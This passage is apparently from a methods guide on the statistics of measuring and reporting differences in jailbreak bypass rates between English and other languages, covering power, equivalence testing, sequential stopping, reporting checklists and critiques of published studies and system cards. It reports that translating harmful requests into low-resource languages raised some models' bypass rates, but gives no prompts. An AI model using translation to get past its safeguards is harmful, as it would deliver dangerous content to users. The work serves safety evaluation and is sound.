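When bypasses are rare, detecting a threefold gap takes about 30 bypasses in total, so halving the bypass rates doubles the number of prompts needed. The last column applies a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons. This lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5% and raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81, which increases every number of prompts by about 70%.

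Other versions of the formula give similar answers. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives 433 patients per group for a trial in which 5% of patients with broken ankles in one group and 10% in the other need further surgery. The choice of test matters more. Fisher's exact test is conservative, so detecting a difference between 1% and 3% takes about 865 prompts per language. The formula also uses a bell-curve approximation, which Gan considers acceptable when at least five events are expected in each group. The figure of 59 in the first row is rough, because it only just meets that condition and Bowyer and colleagues advise against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred observations.

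The assumed rates are a bigger source of error than the formula. If a researcher plans for 2% against 6% and the second rate is really 4%, the power of 373 prompts falls from 80% to 36%, and reaching 80% would take about 1,140 prompts. Published gaps tend to be exaggerated, so planning for the smallest gap that would matter is safer than planning for the most recently reported one.

Gan recommends simulation for designs more complicated than a comparison of two independent samples. The researcher assumes a true bypass rate for each language, generates thousands of artificial datasets with the planned number of prompts, and runs the planned analysis on each. The share of datasets that give a significant result is the estimated power. This works even for designs with no simple power formula, such as a mixed model with several answers per prompt.

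### Measuring a ratio

A sample large enough to detect a gap may still be too small to estimate its size precisely. *Planning Study Size Based on Precision Rather Than Power* (2018) proposes choosing a sample size that makes the confidence interval narrow enough to be useful.

For a rate ratio, the interval's width depends mainly on the number of bypasses. To estimate the ratio to within a factor of two either way, 1.96 standard errors of the log ratio must equal ln(2), or 0.69. The standard error therefore has to be 0.354. With a bypasses in each language, the squared standard error is roughly 1/a + 1/a, so:

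2/a = 0.354² = 0.125, which gives a = 16

If both bypass rates are 1%, getting 16 bypasses in each language takes about 1,600 prompts per language. Estimating the ratio between the rates to within a factor of 1.5 either way takes 47 bypasses in each language, or about 4,700 prompts per language.

Common outcomes can be measured with much smaller samples. *Introduction to Precisely* (Barrett, 2021) describes software for these calculations that expresses precision as the upper confidence limit divided by the lower one. For risks of 40% and 30%, getting an upper limit twice the lower one takes 73 people in one group and 219 in the other. With rates of 1% in both groups, the same precision would take about 6,300 people in each.

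Metcalfe (2011), in *Holding onto power*, objects that planning by interval width leaves only an even chance of detecting the difference that matters. This happens, for example, when the true rates are 5% and 10%. Measuring their ratio to within a factor of two takes about 224 prompts per language. The expected interval is then 1 to 4, so the lower limit would fall below 1 in about half of all studies. Detecting the same gap with 80% power takes 432 prompts per language. But for rates of 2% and 6%, planning by width requires more prompts than planning by power. A researcher who wants both to detect a gap and to measure it therefore needs the larger of the two sample sizes.

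### The gain from using the same prompts

Using the same prompts in every language can reduce the number needed, because the test then depends only on the requests that succeed in one language and not in the other. The saving depends on how many English bypasses recur in translation. For rates of 2% and 6%:

| English bypasses that recur in the other language | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|
| None | about 390 |
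| Half | about 290 |
| All | about 200 |

In the best case, 4% of prompts succeed only in the other language and none succeed only in English. McNemar's exact test needs at least six such discordant pairs for a p-value below 5%, and it takes about 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of getting at least six. The mid-P version needs only five, so about 170 prompts are enough. Fagerland and colleagues found a smaller reduction at higher rates, where detecting a 15-point difference with 80% power took an average of 113 pairs with the exact test and 104 with the mid-P test.

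The overlap is unknown before testing, and a small pilot with two or three bypasses is not enough to estimate it. It is therefore sensible to plan for the number of prompts an unpaired comparison needs, and not rely on pairing to reduce it.

### What common benchmark sizes can detect

The calculation also works in the other direction. If the number of prompts is already fixed, it gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true gap that the study has an 80% chance of detecting. The table does this for Marx and Dunaiski's 47 single requests and 55 conversations, Gaikwad's 75 requests, Deng and colleagues' 315 prompts and AdvBench's 520:

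| Prompts | Detectable rate if English never fails | Detectable rate if English fails 5% of the time | Ratio in the 5% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 16% | 25% | 5.0 |
| 55 | 14% | 23% | 4.6 |
| 75 | 10% | 20% | 3.9 |
| 315 | 2.5% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 520 | 1.5% | 9.5% | 1.9 |

The second column is based on McNemar's exact test and gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of at least six bypasses in the other language. The third uses the formula for independent samples, which is rough for the three smallest sizes and doesn't account for any gain from pairing.

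Reliably detecting a difference between bypass rates of 5% in English and 15% in another language takes about 140 prompts, more than any of the three smallest lists contains. These lists do better when the English bypass rate is zero, but only for a single planned comparison. To reach significance after a Bonferroni correction for four languages, a 47-prompt study would need eight bypasses in one language and none in English, and the lowest rate it could reliably detect would rise from 16% to 21%.

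Gaikwad's experiment was close to the limit of what it could detect. If the true bypass rate were 9.3% in all five languages other than English, and zero in English, each of the five would have a 71% chance of differing significantly from English. One or two would usually fall short of significance, as Tagalog did on the exact test, even though all five had the same true rate.

### What a null result means

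Marx and Dunaiski classified the answers to their single translated requests as harmful or not harmful, pooled all seven models, and tested whether the share of harmful answers differed among English and the four African languages. The difference was not significant (χ² = 8.07 with 4 degrees of freedom, p = 8.9%), and language had no significant effect within any one model. They concluded that language affects whether an answer is nonsensical or irrelevant but "does not determine whether responses are harmful or harmless".

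If a model's true bypass rate were 0% in English and 10% in isiZulu, a paired test on 47 prompts would have only a 33% chance of detecting the difference. If the isiZulu rate were 5%, the chance would be 3%. A non-significant result was therefore likely even if the languages differed by this much, so it does not show that their bypass rates are the same.

There are also hints of a real difference. English had the lowest bypass rate for all seven models, as we would expect if the safeguards worked best in English. The probability of this happening by chance is hard to calculate, because the models answered the same prompts and some of the rates may have been tied. The test also looked for any pattern among the five languages, which made it less likely to detect a gap between English and the rest. If nearly all the variation lay between English and the other four, a single planned comparison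 of English with the rest would have given a p-value as low as 0.5%. We can't tell how much of the variation lay there without the counts for each language.

The bypass rates were mostly low, and that finding doesn't depend on the test. But DeepSeek gave harmful answers to 17.4% of the isiZulu requests, so Marx and Dunaiski's conclusion that translation alone is "insufficient to bypass current LLM safety guardrails" is too strong.

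The useful calculation is the study's power to detect a gap that would matter, chosen without looking at the results. Gan points out that "post hoc" power, which is calculated from the gap the study observed, only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 5% has an observed power of about 50%, however large the study was.

Null results can also appear to confirm one another. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises large replication projects that counted two non-significant results as a successful replication. Researchers can nearly always get two such results by making both studies small enough.

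### Showing that two languages are about equal

No study can show that two bypass rates are exactly equal. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends asking instead whether any difference is too small to matter. Equivalence testing answers this question. The researcher first sets a margin, such as 5 percentage points either way. The usual method, which Lakens (2017) describes in *Equivalence Tests*, uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to check whether the data rule out a difference of 5 points or more. If both are significant at the 5% level, the rates are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

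Three invented results show how this differs from an ordinary test:

| Bypasses | Difference (percentage points) | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 47 and 1 of 47 | 2.1 | −5.3 to 10.1 | No | No |
| 45 of 1,000 and 25 of 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 3.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 25 of 1,000 and 25 of 1,000 | 0 | −1.2 to 1.2 | No | Yes |

The result with 47 prompts is inconclusive because the interval includes both no gap and a gap of 10 points. With 1,000 prompts, a difference between two languages can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

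The margin should be the smallest gap that would change a decision, such as whether to retrain the model, and the researcher has to set it before seeing the data. A margin in percentage points can be too generous when bypasses are rare. Rates of 0.5% and 2% differ by only 1.5 points, but the second is four times the first. A margin set as a ratio avoids this but takes many more prompts. If both true rates are 5%, a study needs about 330 prompts per language for an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 5 points of each other. For the same chance of showing that neither rate is more than double the other, it needs about 680 per language, or about 3,500 if both true rates are 1%.

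A developer may only need to show that safeguards are not much worse in another language. Medical researchers call a test of this kind a non-inferiority trial. In one of Barrett's examples, the true rate is 1% in both groups, and 4,374 observations in each give a 90% chance that the upper 95% limit for the ratio of the rates is at most 2. For a jailbreak test, that means 4,374 prompts and about 44 expected bypasses in each language.

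*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) lists likelihood ratios and Bayes factors as ways to look for evidence of no difference. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, averaging over the possible sizes of the gap. With few bypasses, it also gives only weak evidence. Suppose there are eight bypasses, four in each language, which is the most balanced result possible. The probability of that split is 27.3% if there is no gap, and 11.1% if one language's share of the bypasses was equally likely beforehand to be anything from 0% to 100%. The Bayes factor is therefore only 2.5 in favour of no gap. A 40–40 split gives a factor of about 7.

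Researchers can check the whole procedure directly by comparing two groups known to be the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with two samples from one model. For languages, a researcher could collect two sets of English answers to the same prompts and run the planned comparison on them. A gap between the two sets would reveal a fault in the method.

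### More prompts or more answers per prompt

A budget for 1,000 answers in each language could pay for 1,000 prompts asked once or 100 prompts asked ten times. Miller gives a formula for the minimum detectable effect δ when the same n prompts get K answers in each of two conditions:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/n)

Here ω² is the variance of the true gap across prompts, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of repeated answers to the same prompt. Only the last two terms shrink as K grows.

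As an example, take bypass rates of about 5%, with half the variance of a single answer lying between prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between the prompts' true rates in the two languages:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt, in each language | Detectable gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 100 | No limit | 4.3 |

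For the same total number of answers, using more prompts gives a more precise estimate than collecting more answers per prompt, as it does with a single rate. If new prompts are unavailable, collecting more answers per prompt still helps quite a lot at first, and ten per prompt give most of the benefit of unlimited answers. In Miller's example, with 198 questions and success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

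Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers less variable. Doing so changes the behaviour under study, and it can turn variation between answers to the same prompt into variation between prompts, which repeating the prompts can't reduce. For example, if the true success rates on a set of yes-or-no questions were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each would become either 0% or 100% at temperature zero, and the variance between questions would triple.

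### Looking at the results early

Testing in batches and stopping once the answer is clear can save a lot of money, but each look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. If a researcher tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the overall false alarm rate is about 14%.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, borrow group sequential testing from clinical trials as a remedy. The researcher decides in advance how many times to check the results and uses a stricter significance threshold. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every check, about 1.6% if there are five. A study that runs to the end needs about 23% more prompts than one with a single test, but a large gap will usually end it sooner. The researcher can also plan to stop for equivalence, for futility (when a meaningful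 gap has become unlikely to emerge) or for precision. On a leaderboard of 206 models that handle images and text, stopping once each score had a margin of error of 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost.

Those savings came from scores based on many informative answers. The method relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when bypasses are rare and the early batches contain very few of them. For rates of 2% and 6%, a first batch of 75 prompts would produce one or two bypasses in English and four or five in the other language. O'Brien and Fleming's version suits this case better because it makes early stopping very hard and leaves the final significance threshold at about 4%.

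A simpler option for paired studies is to decide in advance how many discordant pairs to collect and run the test only after collecting them. If three times as many prompts succeed only in the other language as succeed only in English, 30 discordant pairs give McNemar's exact test 80% power. When bypasses are rare, the study keeps testing prompts until it has enough pairs.

Stopping when an interval becomes narrow is risky if the bypass rate is near zero. With a uniform prior, about 70 prompts without a bypass make the 95% Bayesian interval less than 5 points wide, but a model with a true rate of 1% would produce no bypasses in 70 prompts about half the time. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that guards against this. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target.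 This turns a 5-point target into a 1-point target, which takes about 370 prompts without a bypass to meet with the same uniform prior.

In nine trial runs, the tool would have cut 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned answers while hardly changing the scores. But the lowest success rate among the yes-or-no tests was about 5%, so these runs never triggered the safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately. In a simulation of yes-or-no outcomes, the method's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The tool requires prompts in random order, because if they were sorted by harm category, the test could stop before reaching the dangerous categories. For a comparison of languages, each batch should contain the same prompts in every language.

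A researcher who doesn't want to decide in advance how many times to check the results can use "anytime-valid" intervals, whose guarantee holds however often someone checks. They are wider than ordinary intervals at any given sample size. *CELEUS* (2026) builds on this approach and notes that versions exist for drawing prompts without replacement from a fixed list.

### When no more prompts exist

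Sometimes researchers can't add requests, for example because the budget ran out after native speakers had translated 75. They can still measure the difference in bypass rates on those 75 requests to any desired precision by collecting repeated answers to each one. If the requests are meant to represent a wider population, though, repeated answers improve the estimate for that population only up to a limit.

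Making fewer comparisons increases power without requiring more prompts. Naming one main comparison in advance, instead of correcting for ten, reduces the smallest detectable gap by about 23%. Comparing English with the average of several languages also increases power, but it answers a broader question and can hide a much higher bypass rate in one language.

Another option is to grade answers on a scale instead of marking them pass or fail. Pilditch found that graded scores needed fewer answers for the same precision. Rating harmfulness from 1 to 5 could reveal a shift towards more harmful answers even if few of them count as bypasses. However, the average score measures something different from the bypass rate, and a judge may use the middle of the scale differently in each language.

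If the smallest detectable gap is still larger than any plausible one, the researcher should choose an aim that needs fewer prompts. Forty-seven prompts are too few to measure a threefold gap between rates of 2% and 6%, but they have at least a 95% chance of producing one or more bypasses in any language where the true rate is 6.2% or higher.

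## Reporting a comparison and judging one already published

Sabadin and colleagues write in their review that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised a widely deployed model's bypass rate from under 1% to 79%. That sentence omits the model's name, GPT-4, and the fact that the 79%, from Yong and colleagues, allows four attempts per request while the English rate allows only one. Later papers can easily drop such conditions when they quote a headline figure, so a report should state them next to the number and include enough data for a reader to recalculate it.

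### What to report

| Item | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Bypasses and requests in each language | Treating 6 against 2 as if it were 600 against 200 |
| Missing, unclear and excluded responses in each language, with reasons | Mistaking garbled or discarded responses for safe ones |
| The outcome of every request in every language | Analysing the same prompts as if they were separate samples |
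| Attempts per request, and the rule for combining them | Comparing four attempts in one language with one in another |
| Model version, settings, system prompt and test date | Applying an old result to a new model, or a bare model's result to a finished product |
| Where the prompts came from, and who checked the translations | Blaming the language for a change in the request |
| The judge's misses and false alarms in each language, as counts | Mistaking the judge's errors for a gap in safeguards |
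| Every language, model and setting tested | Presenting the most striking of many results as if it were the only one |
| Rate difference and rate ratio, with intervals that allow for repeated prompts | Reading a large ratio as a large or well-measured gap |
| Which comparisons the researchers planned before testing | Treating a pattern found in the data as a confirmed prediction |

Much of this fits in one data file with a row for each response, listing the request number, the language, the attempt, the judge's label and any human label. A reader can then recalculate the rates and see which requests succeeded in both languages and whether most of the missing responses come from one language.

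Other details are lost unless someone records them at the time. Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges, but the thesis behind their paper doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received. Partly for this reason, they warn that their main table doesn't compare jailbreak methods under equal conditions. Before testing, researchers can write a dated plan of about a page that lists the languages, the main comparison, the number of prompts, the judge and the exclusion rule.

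### What existing standards cover

CONSORT, the medical reporting standard for randomised trials, dates from 1996 and was last revised in 2025. For yes-or-no outcomes, it calls for both absolute and relative effects, which in a jailbreak comparison are the rate difference and the rate ratio. It also requires researchers to say which subgroup analyses they planned and which they added later, and to account for participants who dropped out.

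STROBE (2007) covers observational studies, in which researchers compare existing groups instead of assigning people to them. Researchers following it should describe how they examined subgroups and interactions, and consider translating relative risks into absolute ones. Another item covers whether assessment methods were comparable between groups, which in a study of languages means checking the judge in each language. Neither standard covers issues specific to AI models, such as temperature, repeated attempts or translated prompts.

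The closest equivalent for AI companies is STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It covers the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. If a model did the grading, the report should state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human graders or other models. The report should also state what results would have disproved its conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance.

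STREAM's first version covers only tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though McCaslin and colleagues expect it to extend easily to other subjects. It has no item for results by language, translation quality or the outcome of each request. A developer could therefore satisfy every item while reporting only one average over ten languages and checking its judge only in English. Outsiders can also use the checklist to assess a report after publication, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three reports from leading developers.

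Official guidance from 2026 is less directly relevant than its titles suggest. The draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January is voluntary and has a section on analysing and reporting results. In July, a group of government institutes built on that draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). The July document does not cover bypass rates, because it excludes safeguard testing, including automated tests of refusals. It also excludes the interpretation of results.

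Two of its recommendations are still useful. One is to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, which in a comparison of languages means a sample from each language. The other is to record every change made to a test during development, with the reason for it and its effect on the results. Keeping this record matters because researchers may refine the judge's instructions on English responses until they work well, then use them unchanged in languages where they work badly.

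NIST's separate report on statistical models, by Keller and colleagues, recommends that evaluators analyze results with an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions, and say whether a score describes only the listed questions or a wider population of similar ones. The worked examples use 22 language models on three benchmarks, one of them multilingual, but they measure correct answers, not refusals. A researcher who followed this advice would produce better uncertainty intervals but would still need to check the judge and the translations.

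Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, deal with the choice of settings. Most jailbreak methods can run in many configurations, and papers often give only the rate for the best one. Maple and colleagues propose publishing the rate for every configuration tested, along with the best rate, the mean and the share of requests that succeeded in at least one configuration. They also propose a measure of how unrepresentative the best rate is:

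(best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

One method had a mean bypass rate of 16% across 36 configurations on the small model Mistral-7B. The best configuration had a rate of 81%, so the measure was 0.80. Each of the 100 requests succeeded in at least one configuration.

The same format works for a study of several languages. For Yong and colleagues' four low-resource languages, a report would list the highest rate (53%, in Zulu), the mean (35%) and the share of prompts that succeeded in at least one of the four (79%). Listing all three would make readers less likely to mistake 79% for the rate in a typical language.

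The measure depends heavily on which configurations the researchers include. In the Mistral-7B experiment, most configurations had rates near zero. Including only the group of six that worked best, which had a mean rate of 66%, lowers the measure from 0.80 to 0.19. The proposal also doesn't require confidence intervals or checks of the judge. To compare languages, researchers would need to run every configuration in every language, because the best one for English may not be the best one for Swahili.

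Sabadin and colleagues' protocol is the only one of these written for comparing languages. It requires reporting the error rate, number of cases and Wilson interval for each language, with the gap between the lowest and highest error rates as the main result. Because chance alone produces such a gap, the protocol also requires reporting the gap expected if all languages had the same true rate. In their simulations of ten languages with a true error rate of 10%, the average gap was 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per language and 4.6 points with 400.

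In Gaikwad's six-language experiment, the gap between English and the languages with the most bypasses was 10.7 points. If all six languages had the same true rate and the answers were independent, chance would produce a best-to-worst gap of about 8 points on average, and one of at least 10.7 points roughly a fifth of the time. The evidence that English differs from the others is much stronger than this suggests, because there was good reason to single out English before the test, and the best-to-worst gap doesn't take that into account. A study with no planned comparison can usefully lead with the best-to-worst gap, but one with a planned comparison with English should report that comparison first.

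### What a leading laboratory publishes

AI companies publish safety results in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. This is broader than the tests in Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* from August 2025, an abridged evaluation that used only English. But the 2026 results combine all seven languages:

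| Claude Fable 5.1 | Harmless responses | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 5.33% |
| On claude.ai, with its system prompt | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0.47% |

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, changes the failure rate by a factor of eleven. A researcher who tested one language through the website and another through the developer interface could easily mistake the prompt's effect for a difference between languages.

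A combined failure rate doesn't show the rate in any single language. If the seven languages had equal numbers of prompts, the published 5.33% could come from a rate of 5.33% in every language, or from roughly 3% in six languages and 19% in the seventh. The section on harmful requests doesn't report the rate for each language, the number of prompts, or how often the grader erred in each language. Anthropic explains that the grading is deliberately strict, and that many flagged responses discouraged drug use but still contained procedural detail.

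The margins of error are hard to interpret without the number of prompts. If they are ordinary 95% intervals for independent answers, the ±0.73 corresponds to about 3,600 answers. The same table gives ±0.16 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, which would correspond to about 53,000. A reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the number of answers or from the method of calculation.

Anthropic reports other results in more detail. Its *Multilingual support* gives capability scores by language, and Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% of its English score in both Bengali and Swahili. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) reported safe responses to all 300 harmful requests about elections. Because the number of requests is reported, a reader can apply the rule of three and conclude that the true failure rate is probably below 1%. A table of safety results with the number of prompts and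 failures in each language would need only seven rows.

The government institutes' joint test comes much closer to meeting the list above. Vij and colleagues reported prompt counts, human labels and the judge's disagreement with those labels by language. But they anonymized the two models' results, so nobody can use the report to check a particular model.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A comparison between languages can support claims of very different strength. They form a rough ladder, from the claim that needs the least evidence to the one that needs the most:

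| Claim | Evidence needed | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards sometimes fail in this language | One bypass, confirmed by someone who reads the language and has checked the prompt | A judge's unchecked flag |
| They fail more often than in English | The same requests and number of attempts, an interval for the difference that excludes zero, and a check of the judge in both languages | A high rate in one language with no matching English test |
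| They fail about three times as often | Enough bypasses in both languages for a narrow interval, roughly 16 in each to be within a factor of two | A ratio based on a handful of bypasses |
| They fail more often in this language than in another non-English one | A direct comparison of the two, planned in advance or corrected for the number of pairs | Their order in a table |
| The cause is a lack of training data | An experiment that changes the training data and little else | A correlation across a few languages |

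The order is not strict, because a study can show that a model fails more often in Bengali than in Hindi without measuring the ratio of either failure rate to the English rate. All five claims apply only to the model and the kind of requests tested.

Yong and colleagues' results easily support the claim that GPT-4 failed more often in Zulu (53.1%) than in English (1.0%) in 2023. Their data do not settle whether it failed more often in Zulu than in Hmong, because the answer depends on how unclear responses are counted. Deng and colleagues' threefold figure supports the third claim only for an average of three low-resource languages. Anthropic's combined rate doesn't support any of the five claims, because the failures could all have been in other languages.

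Claims about why bypass rates differ need particular care because languages with little training text also differ from English in other ways. Translations are often worse, models understand the requests less well, and judges may make more mistakes. "Lack of training data" can also mean either too little ordinary text in the language or too few examples of refusals in it, and these two problems have different remedies.

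Sabadin and colleagues' tests of moderation models show why training data may not be the whole explanation. PolyGuard was trained on 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi, but that was not enough for it to reliably tell implicit hate from harmless messages in those two. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. The Hindi test used the Latin alphabet, which may explain some of the difficulty, and the scores don't show how much Arabic or Hindi text the model had seen.

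A more convincing test would start with two copies of one model and give only one of them extra refusal training in a language such as Yoruba. If that copy's bypass rate in Yoruba then fell while it still answered harmless requests usefully, that would be good evidence that more refusal data helps. It would not prove that a lack of such data caused the original gap, because the extra training might compensate for some other weakness.

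### A results paragraph for Gaikwad's experiment

Gaikwad's comparison of Swahili and English supports the claim of a higher rate, provided that the judge and the translations are sound. An accurate paragraph could read:

> Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received the same 75 harmful requests once each in English and in machine translation into five other languages. An automated judge, Llama-Guard-3-1B, flagged 8 of 75 responses in Swahili (10.7%, 95% interval 5.5% to 19.7%) and 0 of 75 in English (0% to 4.9%). The difference is 10.7 percentage points (3.6 to 19.7). It remains significant after Holm's correction for five comparisons with English (exact McNemar test, uncorrected p = 0.8%). The English count is zero, so the data give no useful estimate of the rate ratio. Errors in judging or translation may account for some or all of the difference. The results do not show that Swahili has a higher rate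 than the other four translated languages, or why it differs from English. These figures exclude 25 copyright requests per language, which mainly tested the model's ability to write in each language.

An abstract has room for only one sentence, which should include the counts: "An automated judge flagged 8 of 75 responses in Swahili and none of 75 in English." If a Swahili speaker confirmed that even one of the eight flagged responses was a bypass of a correctly translated request, the paragraph could also state that the model's safeguards sometimes fail in Swahili. To confirm the gap, the speaker would need to check all eight, and someone would need to read the English responses for bypasses the judge missed.

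Six bypasses in one language and two in the other, from 75 requests in each, would need more cautious wording. If one request succeeded in both languages, the difference is 5.3 points with an interval from −2.1 to 13.7. The report should say that bypasses occurred in both languages and that the test was too small to show which has the higher rate. The abstract should not include "three times as likely", even qualified as "preliminary".

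### Publishing outcomes without harmful text

Readers need the outcome of each request to repeat a paired analysis, but publishing harmful prompts and the answers they produced could help people misuse a model. Publishing the outcomes in a separate file that lists only request numbers, languages, attempts and labels resolves most of this conflict. That file is enough to calculate every rate, interval and paired test, and it contains nothing harmful.

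Some risk remains if the request numbers match a public collection, because the file then shows which known requests work in which language. Researchers can replace the original numbers with random ones, but each request must have the same random number in every language so that its results can still be paired. Other researchers can then no longer combine results from studies that used the same collection. Alternatively, researchers can keep the original numbers and wait to publish the file until the developer has had time to respond.

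Readers need the prompts and responses, as well as the labels, to check whether a translation was accurate or a flagged response was really harmful. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details of this kind to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including that party's statement in the public report. The third party could read a random sample of prompts and responses in each language. Its statement should give the number checked and the number of errors found in each language, because a general assurance that the labels were reliable can hide large differences between languages. The third party would also need readers of every language tested, who may be hard to find for Javanese or isiXhosa.

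Publishing the prompts also carries a risk even when they are harmless to read, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and later models will then look safer than they are. According to the International Network's guidance, keeping test questions private reduces this risk. Vij and colleagues instead made their translated prompts public, which lets anyone repeat the test on a new model. A reasonable compromise is to publish part of the prompt list, so that others can inspect its quality, and keep a random part private for future tests.

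### Early warnings about under-served languages

Strict standards could delay warnings for the people who most need them. Testing thousands of prompts with native-speaking reviewers is expensive, and researchers working on Yoruba or Twi often have less money than those working on English. If they can't publish until they have precise estimates, the problem may go unreported, and developers may assume their models are safe in those languages.

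Not every report should have to meet a minimum sample size. A researcher who confirms a serious bypass should tell the developer at once, without waiting for a comparison with English. Larger samples are necessary only for claims about how often failures happen. Vij and colleagues showed how to publish early by calling their findings indicative and stating that most languages had few annotators and that the results came from a single run per language.

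Most items on the reporting list also take little extra work. Maple and colleagues say of their own proposal that researchers who tried several configurations already have the responses and mainly need to report them. The same is true of counts, exclusions, attempts and model versions. Checking the judge and the translations takes time and money, but in a small study with eight flagged responses, it means reading those eight and a sample of the rest.

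False warnings can also harm the speakers they are meant to protect. A developer who believes safeguards are weak in Yoruba may make the model refuse more in Yoruba. If the gap came from the judge's mistakes, this would mainly deny Yoruba speakers answers to ordinary questions. Sabadin and colleagues describe the same danger in moderation, where raising a system's sensitivity without enough data in a language silences more of its speakers. A warning based on a few bypasses should therefore lead to a larger test in that language before anyone changes the safeguards, unless the confirmed failures are serious enough to need fixing immediately.
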